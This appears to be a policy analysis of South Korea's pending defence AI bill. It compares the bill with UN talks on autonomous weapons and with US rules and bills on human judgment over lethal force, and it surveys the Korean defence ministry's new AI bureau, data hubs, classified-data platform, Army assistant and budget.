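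That dialogue follows a meeting in Geneva from 15 to 17 June, which the United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia rejected anything binding, and the meeting ended without agreement on measures. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-jin, proposed that states use the following months to think about next steps for the Assembly.

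### The separate talks on autonomous weapons

A separate set of UN talks deals only with autonomous weapons. On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining them, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In the last 15 hours of negotiation, American and Russian diplomats reportedly deleted wording that would have required these weapons to work in a "predictable and reliable" manner. Yu (2026) relays this claim in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, citing a report based on anonymous sources. The Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 complained in October that phrases on human control had also disappeared after three years of discussion.

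In November, 128 states agreed to spend the next two years drafting an international instrument. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a binding ban. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that it is still undecided whether the instrument will be binding.

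Two years from November 2026 is November 2028, about six months after South Korea's defence AI bill lapses if the present National Assembly has not passed it. The bill's sponsors therefore cannot wait to copy an international definition of human control. The most detailed drafts available to them are American, because the EU AI Act excludes military systems.

### Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own rule

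Since 2012, US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has required that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, so an officer who decides where and when to release a weapon may already have exercised enough judgment to comply.

Senior officials review a weapon before formal development and again before the forces receive it. According to Breaking Defense, the deputy secretary can waive one or both reviews if the military need is urgent. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the version of the directive that took effect on 25 January 2023 also created a working group to support the reviewers. In Lawfare's assessment, this version made the rule clearer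 without changing much of its substance.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so the details here are from the 2023 version.

The dispute over the update is partly about definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for a limited revision, because people who argue about autonomous weapons disagree on what the term means. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat a whole kill chain as a weapon system. That would presumably bring software such as Maven under the directive, even though Maven fires nothing. South Korea would face the same choice, since most of the combat AI its ministry plans would advise commanders.

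Directive 3000.09 resembles a Korean internal directive (훈령). It has lasted for 14 years under presidents of both parties, which suggests that a military can have a stable rule without a statute. But Congress did not vote on it, and a president could issue a memorandum ordering a rewrite.

### A steering committee for future AI

The American defence policy act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. According to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, the committee is to prepare policy for systems more advanced than any that exist today, including artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at almost any mental task. It also has to study whether commanders could still override such systems, and what adversaries are building.

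The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. The other members include the services' vice chiefs and the chief digital and AI officer. The Pentagon had to form the committee by 1 April 2026 and must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the first deadline.

This is the American body most similar to the committee in the Korean bill. It has no power over any particular weapon and is not required to include outside members, but Congress set its membership, the questions it must address and the date its report is due. The public summaries of the Korean bill include none of these three details, which would be easy to add to the bill.

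### The Coons-Reed bill

Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced their bill on 8 June 2026, after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its AI in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, calls the Pentagon's response unprecedented and coercive. According to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI*, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company is challenging the designation in court.

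The bill is hardly hostile to military AI. Under the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), it would be Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, with rigorous human oversight. Most of the text turns the directive's reviews into law and extends them:

1. Before prototyping or formal development, the under secretary for research and engineering checks the design. The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for new instructions. Lawyers carry out a first review, and a plan for realistic testing must exist.
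2. Before the forces receive the system, the under secretary checks it again, in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Training and controls must have been shown to work, and somebody must be monitoring for changes in the data or surroundings that could make the system fail.
3. The approval lasts three years. The Pentagon's director of operational testing also has to make sure that the system works against an enemy who adapts, and can order new tests after changes.

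The defense secretary would have to report to Congress every year until 2037. The bill would also forbid three uses of AI: deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, tracking people in the United States without a legal basis, and applying lethal force through autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

The last ban is the weakest part of the bill. It defines two "levels of human judgment" by how many people a failure would put at risk, few at level 1 and more at level 2, but does not specify what a person has to do at either level. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* makes a similar criticism of the version that a Senate committee later adopted.

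There are ten exceptions. Some are sensible, such as the one for systems that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, because a person could not approve each shot in time. Others cover mines and unguided bombs. One exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a lawyer could argue that this includes software that only recommends targets. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this, because the reviews cover "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons. The Korean drafters should still avoid the ambiguity, because it affects the kind of software their military is buying.

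The tenth exception is for weapons that no operator watches continuously. The secretary could use one after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, but only if no defence committee of Congress objected within 30 days. This committee veto is the only outside control over a particular weapon in the texts discussed here. Courts may strike it down, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by itself, and a single committee has a weaker claim to that power than a chamber.

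Under the Coons-Reed bill, a "substantially similar variant" of an approved system counts as approved. The Korean corps's launcher-detection program from the earlier example has the same purpose, the same screen and nearly the same code after retraining. An official could therefore pass it without a new review, even though it now flags more milk lorries. The director of testing could still order a test of the change, but that would depend on the director's staff and money, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

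S. 4707 has not advanced as a separate bill, and BillTrack50's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) still listed it in committee in the summer. But on 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence policy act for fiscal 2027, in which the Republican majority agreed to include provisions that largely follow the bill. The committee also added useful requirements that systems keep records of the data and logic behind target selection and that the Pentagon collect reports of failures and near misses in one place.

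The House of Representatives' version is lighter. It mostly requires the Pentagon to update its directive and lets it decide the details. By 15 October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). It is unclear whether the two chambers have since agreed on a text, or whether the Senate's AI provisions are still in it.

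### The House bill on human authority

Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett announced a much shorter bill, H.R. 9729, in July 2026. It deals with the moment of attack and contains nothing on development or testing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) covers any use of force involving an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system", so it clearly includes decision-support software. The Pentagon would have to:

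- identify each person responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force;
- involve a person in every intentionally lethal use, whether through "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop";
- for the first five years, make sure that a commander or operator checks each target against a second source, or against data that AI alone did not generate.

The rules exempt missile defence and other systems designed to intercept weapons used against the United States or its forces. The Pentagon would have to send Congress one report, within a year, that includes how often the rules had prevented or delayed the use of force. The sponsors evidently expect complaints about speed and want figures. But the report doesn't have to count the wrong targets that the rules caught, so Congress would see the drawbacks of the checks without their benefits.

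In Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, Beyer said that no machine should have the power to decide by itself to kill a person. The bill is weaker than that because the word "or" means oversight alone would be enough. Someone who watches twenty drones on a screen and could in theory stop any of them is exercising oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) makes a different objection, that control involves more than "who clicks last".

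The duty to check targets is the best idea in these texts, because it requires an action an investigator can verify afterwards. It would also answer a question that the Korean bill's summaries leave open. The artillery officer with forty seconds could not rely on the software's ranking alone. Looking at the drone video, which takes a few seconds, would probably suffice, because the video comes from a camera rather than from the software.

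The check might not have saved the school in Minab. A commander who compared Maven's recommendation with the outdated database entry behind it would have complied with the bill, because AI did not generate that entry, but would have repeated the mistake. A better clause would require the second source to be independent of the first and recent enough to show what is at the target site now.

The bill went to the House Armed Services Committee, and there is no sign that it has advanced since. Axios considered the yearly defence act the most likely route for any such limits. Barrett had already tried that route in June. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) contains Barrett's proposal to ban offensive lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. The proposal would let the defence secretary waive the ban, but its outcome is not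 established.

### How the texts compare

| Text | Scope | Who decides on lethal force | Testing | Outside oversight | Reporting | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean defence AI bill | Life cycle of defence AI; exact definition not established | Not established | Not established | New committee; its independence not established | Not established | Pending; would be a statute |
| Korean-Dutch UN resolution | Military AI in general | No binding rule | No duty | None | UN summary of the 2026 talks | Not binding |
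| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Autonomy in weapons | Commanders and operators, with "appropriate" judgment | Reviews before development and before fielding; waiver possible | None; Pentagon officials review | Not established | Internal rule in force; update ordered |
| Steering committee, fiscal 2026 | AI beyond today's systems | No rule; studies human override | No duty for individual systems | None; members come from the Pentagon | One report to Congress by 31 January 2027 | Statute |
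| Coons-Reed bill | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities, with ten exceptions | "Appropriate" human judgment; no AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Two reviews, valid for three years, and realistic tests | Committees of Congress can block some unsupervised weapons | Yearly until 2037 | Pending; much of it is in the Senate's draft defence act |
| House bill H.R. 9729 | Any use of force with autonomous or AI-enabled systems, except missile defence | A named person; oversight, approval or a human in the loop | None; second-source check of targets for five years | None | One report within a year | Pending |

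The Korean bill has the widest scope and the fewest known rules. This isn't necessarily a fault, since decrees could supply the detail. However, the American drafts show that a rule on human control can fit on a page. H.R. 9729 has only one section besides the one that gives its title.

A Korean law could also require reports without limiting what the forces do. Senator Peter Welch's AWARE Act of 2024, which never became law, took that approach. *The Artificial Intelligence Weapons Accountability and Risk Evaluation (AWARE) Act*, a summary from Welch's office, describes a register of AI weapons, targeting programs and the decision-support systems behind them. The Pentagon would have assessed each one every year, and again whenever the underlying model changed, for risks such as civilian harm and a bias towards escalation. Congress would have received the register, with a secret annex where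 necessary. According to the summary, the act would not have restricted any existing operation. Sponsors who prefer a framework to regulation, as Boo does, could accept a clause like that fairly easily.

### Does South Korea need to write its principles into its own law?

The argument that South Korea would look hypocritical without a law on military AI is not very strong. Diplomats can promote a principle that is not in their own country's laws, and most of the 171 states that supported the resolution in October presumably have no such law.

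A better argument is that the principles have no effect on a particular officer or supplier until a domestic rule applies them. The Seoul blueprint makes people responsible for military AI but doesn't specify whether that means the officer who fired, the planner who accepted the error rate or the company that hid a fault. A directive could settle this for the officer and the planner, but an administration can quickly reopen such rules, as recently happened in the United States. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and five months later the president ordered directive 3000.09 to be rewritten. Under a policy of "any lawful use", only the limits in the law remain, and a South Korean government could make the same change.

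The best argument against enacting the principles is that they are too vague. Diplomats chose words that almost every country could support, and a court could do little with them. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has been part of official American policy since 2012, and people still argue about what it means. If the Assembly copied such a phrase into an Act, the ministry could declare that it already complied, and the Act might make matters worse by making weak practice look legally approved. In the meantime, the law of war binds South Korean forces.

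Opponents of a statute can also argue that North Korea, which voted against the resolution in 2025, would not follow South Korean rules in a war. This is a serious objection to requiring human approval of every interception, when hundreds of rockets may be in the air at once, and both American bills exempt that case. But it is a poor reason to oppose testing software or checking a target against a recent image, because those rules also keep South Korean guns from wasting shells on civilian lorries while the real launcher escapes.

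A Korean version would still need to distinguish defence from attack carefully. H.R. 9729 exempts systems designed to "engage" weapons that an enemy is using against American forces. South Korean artillery that fires back at a rocket launcher arguably engages such a weapon. If the exemption covered it, the rule would not apply to one of the most likely uses of targeting software on the peninsula. A Korean version should limit the exemption to shooting down weapons already in the air.

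On balance, South Korea has good reason to enact a few procedures, such as a test before deployment and a second check of each target, to put into practice the principles it promotes at the UN. These procedures are specific enough for a court or an investigator to apply, and they don't depend on what 128 governments manage to draft in Geneva by 2028. South Korea doesn't need to enact the principles themselves, and copying their wording would achieve little.

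## The ministry's institutions and the bill's progress to December 2026

The defence AI bill was apparently still pending on 5 December 2026, with no public report of a committee vote or passage. In the last official statement on the bill, on 7 October, the defence ministry told the National Defense Committee that it was seeking enactment within the year, as 이 reported. By then the ministry had built much of the organisation it wanted for military AI without waiting for the bill.

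### The bill's record since January

Little is public about how the committee has handled the bill. On 17 March, seven weeks after the filing, Defense Minister Ahn Gyu-back presented the year's work to its members. The Ministry of National Defense's *Fully Committed to Building an Advanced, Strong Military Trusted by the People* (2026) lists six priorities from that meeting, including reform to create an "AI-based robust military", but does not mention the bill.

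The committee almost certainly did not pass the bill in April. The bill is also missing from the Ministry of National Defense's account of 14 April, when the committee passed 19 bills. That account covers changes to the laws on conscription, arms purchases, defence technology and the arms industry, and the new Act on defence semiconductors. It doesn't list all 19 bills, so the omission is not proof, but it includes a longer deadline for reporting arms exports, and a new Act on AI would have been bigger news. In October the ministry still described the bill only as filed in January.

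It is less clear whether members had discussed the bill by then. Under the Assembly's rules, a new Act normally goes on the committee's agenda automatically about 50 days after referral. If the Speaker referred this bill promptly, it was due on the agenda around 20 March and should have come up by the April meeting, unless the chair and the parties' secretaries agreed to hold it back. Even after reaching the agenda, a bill can sit in a subcommittee for the rest of the term. There is no public report of a hearing, a subcommittee reading or an amended text.

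The semiconductor bill moved much faster than the AI bill. Yonhap's *Cabinet approves new bill to enhance development of homegrown defense semiconductor tech* reports that the cabinet approved it for promulgation after the Assembly passed it, and that it was to take effect as early as the last quarter of the year. Apart from advance purchases of products that use domestic technology, its design is close to the AI bill's, so design probably didn't delay the AI bill. Chips are probably an easier subject because a bill on them doesn't require a decision about whether machines may choose targets.

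The Assembly reorganised its committees at mid-term, the People Power Party stayed away until 21 July, and Kang Shin-chul replaced Ahn as defence minister. Any of these could also have held up the bill for some months, but neither the committee nor the sponsors have publicly explained the delay.

Government support became much more explicit in September. On the 2nd, the defence ministry presented its plan for "sovereign AI" together with a defence AI law, as 오 reported. Six days later, the National AI Strategy Committee held a briefing on its first year. *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다* (박, 2026) reports that the committee promised to support the law's speedy enactment and the development of a defence-specific AI model.

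Under the national action plan, the defence ministry was to introduce a defence AI Act by the end of June. In its October report, the ministry named the lawmakers' January bill as the one it wanted, so it had evidently adopted their text. This spared the ministry the long preparation that government bills require, but it now has to get any change it wants through the committee as an amendment.

The AI Basic Act took 30 days to get from the science committee's vote to the plenary's. At that pace, the National Defense Committee would have had to approve the defence bill by 1 December for the plenary to pass it by the 31st. The regular session ends on 9 December, though the Assembly can call an extraordinary one. As of 5 December, enactment in 2026 was still possible but looked unlikely. If the bill misses the ministry's target, the Assembly can still pass it until May 2028.

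### An assistant minister and a bureau for AI

The cabinet approved the ministry's most important new post four weeks before the 33 lawmakers filed their bill. On 19 December 2025 the ministry gave notice that it would appoint an assistant minister for AI and other advanced technology. Ji (2025), in *South Korean Defence Ministry to restore North Korea policy division*, reports that the post would cover AI planning, the development of the forces, military information systems and logistics. The cabinet approved the reorganisation on 30 December, according to MLex's *South Korea to restructure defense ministry to drive military AI adoption* (2025).

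The assistant minister oversees a new Defense AI Planning Bureau. The ministry formed it from its Advanced Force Planning Bureau, apparently the same office that had coordinated AI since the summer of 2025 under a different English name. The bureau kept its existing staff and gained a division for making and coordinating AI policy, with seven additional staff. That is a small addition for a policy that covers three services, a weapons laboratory and a purchasing agency. The ministry also made permanent its division for teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles.

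Putting AI and logistics under one assistant minister makes sense because that official can give instructions to both sides. A program that predicts which trucks will break down is useless if the supply branch ignores it. The draft decree to give the post a seat on the acquisition committee changed a single job title, needed no extra money and drew no notable public comments.

The assistant minister may not be the "chief AI officer" the ministry was supposed to have by June 2026. The action plan describes ministries' chief AI officers as vice-ministerial officials, one rank above an assistant minister. Presumably the vice minister represents the ministry in the government's council of chief AI officers, while the assistant minister runs the daily work.

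By October the ministry could report that both the post and the bureau were in place, which is strong evidence that it didn't need an Act to organise itself. But a future government could abolish the assistant minister's post by decree, without a vote in the Assembly. Roh Moo-hyun's government abolished it in 2006, and it took almost 20 years to return.

### Five hubs for companies and universities

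The defence AI hubs (국방 AX거점) are sites where the military, companies and universities work together on military data. The ministry has assigned each one to a part of the forces:

| Hub | Military body | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Yongsan, central Seoul | Joint Chiefs of Staff | Command and control, using classified data |
| Pangyo, south of Seoul | Army | Robots for dangerous tasks, with Ajou University |
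| Daejeon | Army | AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps, with the technical university KAIST |
| Busan | Navy and Marine Corps | Maritime logistics |
| Yangjae, southern Seoul | Air Force | Automatic target recognition |

The Pangyo hub opened first, on 12 October, in a district full of technology companies. Developers there will collect data from physical trials to train humanoid and many-legged robots, according to *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026). The robots are meant to clear mines, dispose of explosives and look for dangerous chemicals. Kang told about 150 guests that the hubs combine the forces' field experience with the technology of universities and industry.

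The action plan had set a June deadline for the hubs, so the first opened about four months late. In its October report, the ministry said that secured data areas would be running at all five sites that month and that it would finish widening civilian access in December. It is unclear whether the other four hubs have opened.

Mine-clearing robots were a sensible place to begin. If a robot misjudges a piece of metal, the most likely loss is the robot itself, as long as soldiers don't walk over ground it has wrongly marked as safe. Mistakes at the Yangjae or Yongsan hubs could lead much more directly to an attack on the wrong target, so those hubs need stricter tests. The ministry's public descriptions of them cover research subjects and access to data, but not who checks the results.

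### How a secured data area works

The Korean name for the secured area, 안심존, means roughly "safe zone". Its purpose is to let outsiders work with data that they may not take away. The ministry has released few details of its own procedure, but such areas generally work like this:

1. The owner of the data chooses what a project needs and removes the rest. For a vehicle recogniser, the military might keep the drone images and delete the coordinates and unit names.
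2. It vets the developers, who then use terminals that have no internet connection and do not accept private storage devices.
3. Staff scan any code or ready-made model that the developers want to bring in.
4. The developers train and test their model on computers inside the area.
5. Staff inspect whatever the developers want to take out. A table of error rates will normally pass, while the original images stay inside.

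This would be a large improvement on sending software and design files by e-mail. A start-up could test its program on real military images without owning a copy.

Trained models are the difficult case because they can retain traces of their training data, which a skilled attacker can sometimes recover. A company that takes its aircraft-recognition model out of Yangjae may therefore take traces of military data with it, without the company or the military realising. The safest rule is to keep such models on military computers, but this prevents the company from using what it has learned in its civilian products, which makes the work less attractive. The company may also struggle to investigate a fault that soldiers report a year later.

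### A platform for classified data

The hubs need computers and organised data. In July 2026 the ministry and the National Information Society Agency, a government body for digital projects, published a preliminary specification for a new platform. The platform is expected to cost about 21.4 billion won and take 15 months from contract signing. *군사비밀 데이터도 AI 학습에 활용* (강, 2026) describes it as an upgrade of a 2023 platform.

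The old platform let developers use unclassified data about supplies, personnel and finance. That was enough for a program that forecasts demand for boots, but not for one that recognises artillery, because much of the data from weapons and command systems is secret. The new version is meant to handle both. It has four parts:

- a cloud with additional graphics processors, which developers can share;
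- a data platform that gathers and cleans the services' scattered files and lists them in a searchable catalogue;
- tools for building, training, testing, deploying and running models;
- a portal that gives users access to all of these.

To protect the classified files, the platform requires users to prove their identity in more than one way, such as with a password and a card. It also encrypts data in storage and in transit and keeps a history of the data.

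That history could matter for safety as well as secrecy. If someone discovered that 2,000 training images labelled as tanks actually showed tractors, a good history would identify every model trained on them, and the military could retrain those first. The platform can make this possible, but no public rule makes anyone responsible for ordering the retraining.

Even a platform contract signed in September 2026 would run until December 2027, when a finished general-purpose military model is due under the action plan. The data catalogue is due by June 2027. Unless the contractor delivers the platform in stages, developers will have to train the general model elsewhere or finish it late.

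The hubs and the platform somewhat weaken the case for using a new Act to open up data. The ministry evidently thinks it can train models on classified files under existing law if the files stay in places it controls. An Act would be more useful for what happens outside those places, such as a company's right to reuse a model trained on secret images.

### Arvis, the Army's assistant

The Army developed Arvis, a generative AI system, in-house in August 2025 and put it into service in 2026. It first showed Arvis to the press on 28 October at the 9th Infantry Division in Goyang, which tests technology for the Army's "smart unit" programme. Hwang (2026) writes in *Can't answer it all, but South Korean Army AI cuts paperwork* that Arvis's answers may at first seem underwhelming compared with those of commercial AI.

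At the demonstration, Arvis replied that it lacked the information to answer questions about Kim Jong-un's whereabouts and how to get to Pyongyang. The replies are mildly reassuring, since an invented answer would have been far worse, but they are weak evidence of reliability because these questions are easy to recognise as unanswerable. A harder test would be a question about a regulation that the Army changed last year, because an outdated answer would sound normal.

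Arvis went from development to service in at most about a year and a half, far faster than the weapons cycles that the action plan criticises. The comparison is a little unfair, since a paperwork assistant doesn't need to withstand jamming or gunfire. But Arvis does show that the Army can field low-risk software quickly without a special law.

An Army official also demonstrated an AI system on a smartphone-like device strapped to the chest of a mannequin in uniform. The system runs on the device, so a soldier could use it without a network connection. The same hardware could serve as a manual for looking up first-aid procedures or as a decision-support system that recommends which house a squad should fire at. The military could turn the first into the second with a software update, and the public record contains no rule on who would have to approve it.

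### The 2027 budget and the missing AI figure

The government has proposed a defence budget of 73.2777 trillion won for 2027. According to 이, that is 5.6 trillion won (8.2%) more than in 2026, the largest increase in money terms so far. About half of the increase would go to new weapons and equipment, raising that part of the budget by 13.8% to 22.7112 trillion won. The ministry gives drones and defences against drones as examples of what it would buy.

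It is unclear how much of this is for AI. The equipment budget is a poor substitute for an AI figure, because most of it will presumably go to things like aircraft, missiles and ships. MLex's *South Korea eyes sharp rise in funding for AI projects* describes a sharp increase in the previous year's proposal, for 2026, but its public summary doesn't give an amount.

AI spending is difficult to count. If a new missile contains image-recognition software, the ministry could count the whole missile, only the software, or nothing. But the ministry publishes totals for other categories that cut across the budget. Its October report gives a 29% increase for the forces meant to counter North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles, a category that includes drones, fighter aircraft and several kinds of interceptor. It could define an AI category in the same way and explain what it counted.

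The only precise figure for a big AI project is the 21.4 billion won for the data platform. That equals about 0.03% of the proposed 2027 budget, and the ministry will probably spread it over more than one year. This seems cheap for a system that many other AI projects depend on.

How the ministry divides the money may matter as much as the amount. At an August seminar covered by ZDNet Korea, one proposal was to build military AI as a "full stack", from computers and data up to command systems. This would require changes in how the military budgets and states its needs. An artillery unit, for example, might ask for a better target recogniser, but no single unit has much reason to ask for the shared data catalogue that every recogniser needs.

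The ministry can fix part of this itself, and it already merged several steps of the requirements procedure in July. The constitution required the Assembly to pass the 2027 budget by 2 December, but it is unclear whether the Assembly did so.

### The November framework for AI legislation

On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework for all future laws on AI, to bring some order to the many proposals. In the 29 months since the present Assembly began, members and the government had proposed 477 bills that mention AI, or about 16 a month. The previous Assembly had 170 in four years, fewer than four a month.

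박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*, describes the framework's contents. It sorts AI laws into four fields: developing AI, spreading its use in other sectors, safety and trust, and preventing misuse. It also sets four directions for new legislation:

- centre it on the AI Basic Act;
- close the legislative gap in defence and security;
- make the rules more predictable for businesses;
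- respond at once when AI causes harm.

Ministries should consider amending the AI Basic Act or another existing law before they propose a new one. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice-chair, said the aim was for ministries to follow a common direction when they write or amend their own laws. He also said that companies should be able to predict the rules and the public should be able to feel safe (조벼리, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*).

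The call to close the defence gap supports the defence AI bill, but the preference for amendments weighs against it. An official who dislikes the bill could argue that the Assembly should close the gap by amending existing laws, such as by narrowing Article 4(2) of the AI Basic Act or adding articles on AI to the Acts on defence research, information systems and purchasing.

The other reading is more convincing. The committee listed defence separately because the AI Basic Act leaves it out, and in September it had promised to support enacting a defence AI law quickly. It would probably not have turned against that law two months later without saying so. Amending three or four defence Acts would also take the Assembly longer than finishing one bill, and would spread the rules for a single targeting program across several Acts.

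Even so, the framework could change the bill's content. If legislation is to centre on the AI Basic Act, the defence law should use the same definitions, and its scope should begin exactly where the exclusion in Article 4(2) does. The science ministry could also question whether the military needs its own policy centre when the AI Basic Act already provides for one. The sponsors would then have to justify a separate centre, and could reasonably argue that a civilian one could not easily work with secret material.

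The framework also calls for closing the gap in both defence and security. The bill probably wouldn't cover the National Intelligence Service's own AI, so passing it would close only part of the gap the committee identified.

The framework does not bind the Assembly, whose members can file and pass any AI bill. It has more influence on ministries, which must act on the committee's recommendations. It is most likely to affect the defence bill through the opinions ministries submit while the National Defense Committee works on the text.

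### What enactment would still change

By December 2026 the argument that the military needed a law to organise its work on AI was much weaker than in January, because the ministry had a senior official for AI, a bureau, a research institute, at least one hub and a project for sharing classified data. If the bill only created more bodies, it could slow that work down. The assistant minister would have to deal with a new defence AI committee as well as the acquisition committee and the defence subcommittee of the National AI Strategy Committee, and all of them might try to influence the same plan.

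An Act would still add authority outside the ministry, because the assistant minister cannot instruct the science ministry or the intelligence service. A statutory committee that included both could settle a dispute over who certifies the general-purpose model, for example.

The bill would also give some permanence to the three-year plan and the committee, which would survive a change of government. Its public summaries do not mention the assistant minister or the bureau, so a later government could presumably abolish both while obeying the Act. A statute could also make funding easier to obtain, as with the allowance for cyber specialists.

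The most valuable addition would be a check by someone who does not promote the technology. The government created the assistant minister's post to support the development and use of AI, and the same official now oversees AI planning and sits on the committee that approves purchases. This arrangement is well suited to getting programs into service, but not to stopping one that performs badly, for example by failing in snow. None of the new offices has the publicly stated task of stopping such programs. An Act could give that task to a tester outside the assistant minister's chain of command.

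In its October report, the ministry promised to update the list of targets near the North Korean border. It can do that without a new law, and has good reason to after the attack on the school in Minab. But an Act could require the ministry to record when each entry was last checked and to tell the National Defense Committee each year how many entries were too old to use.
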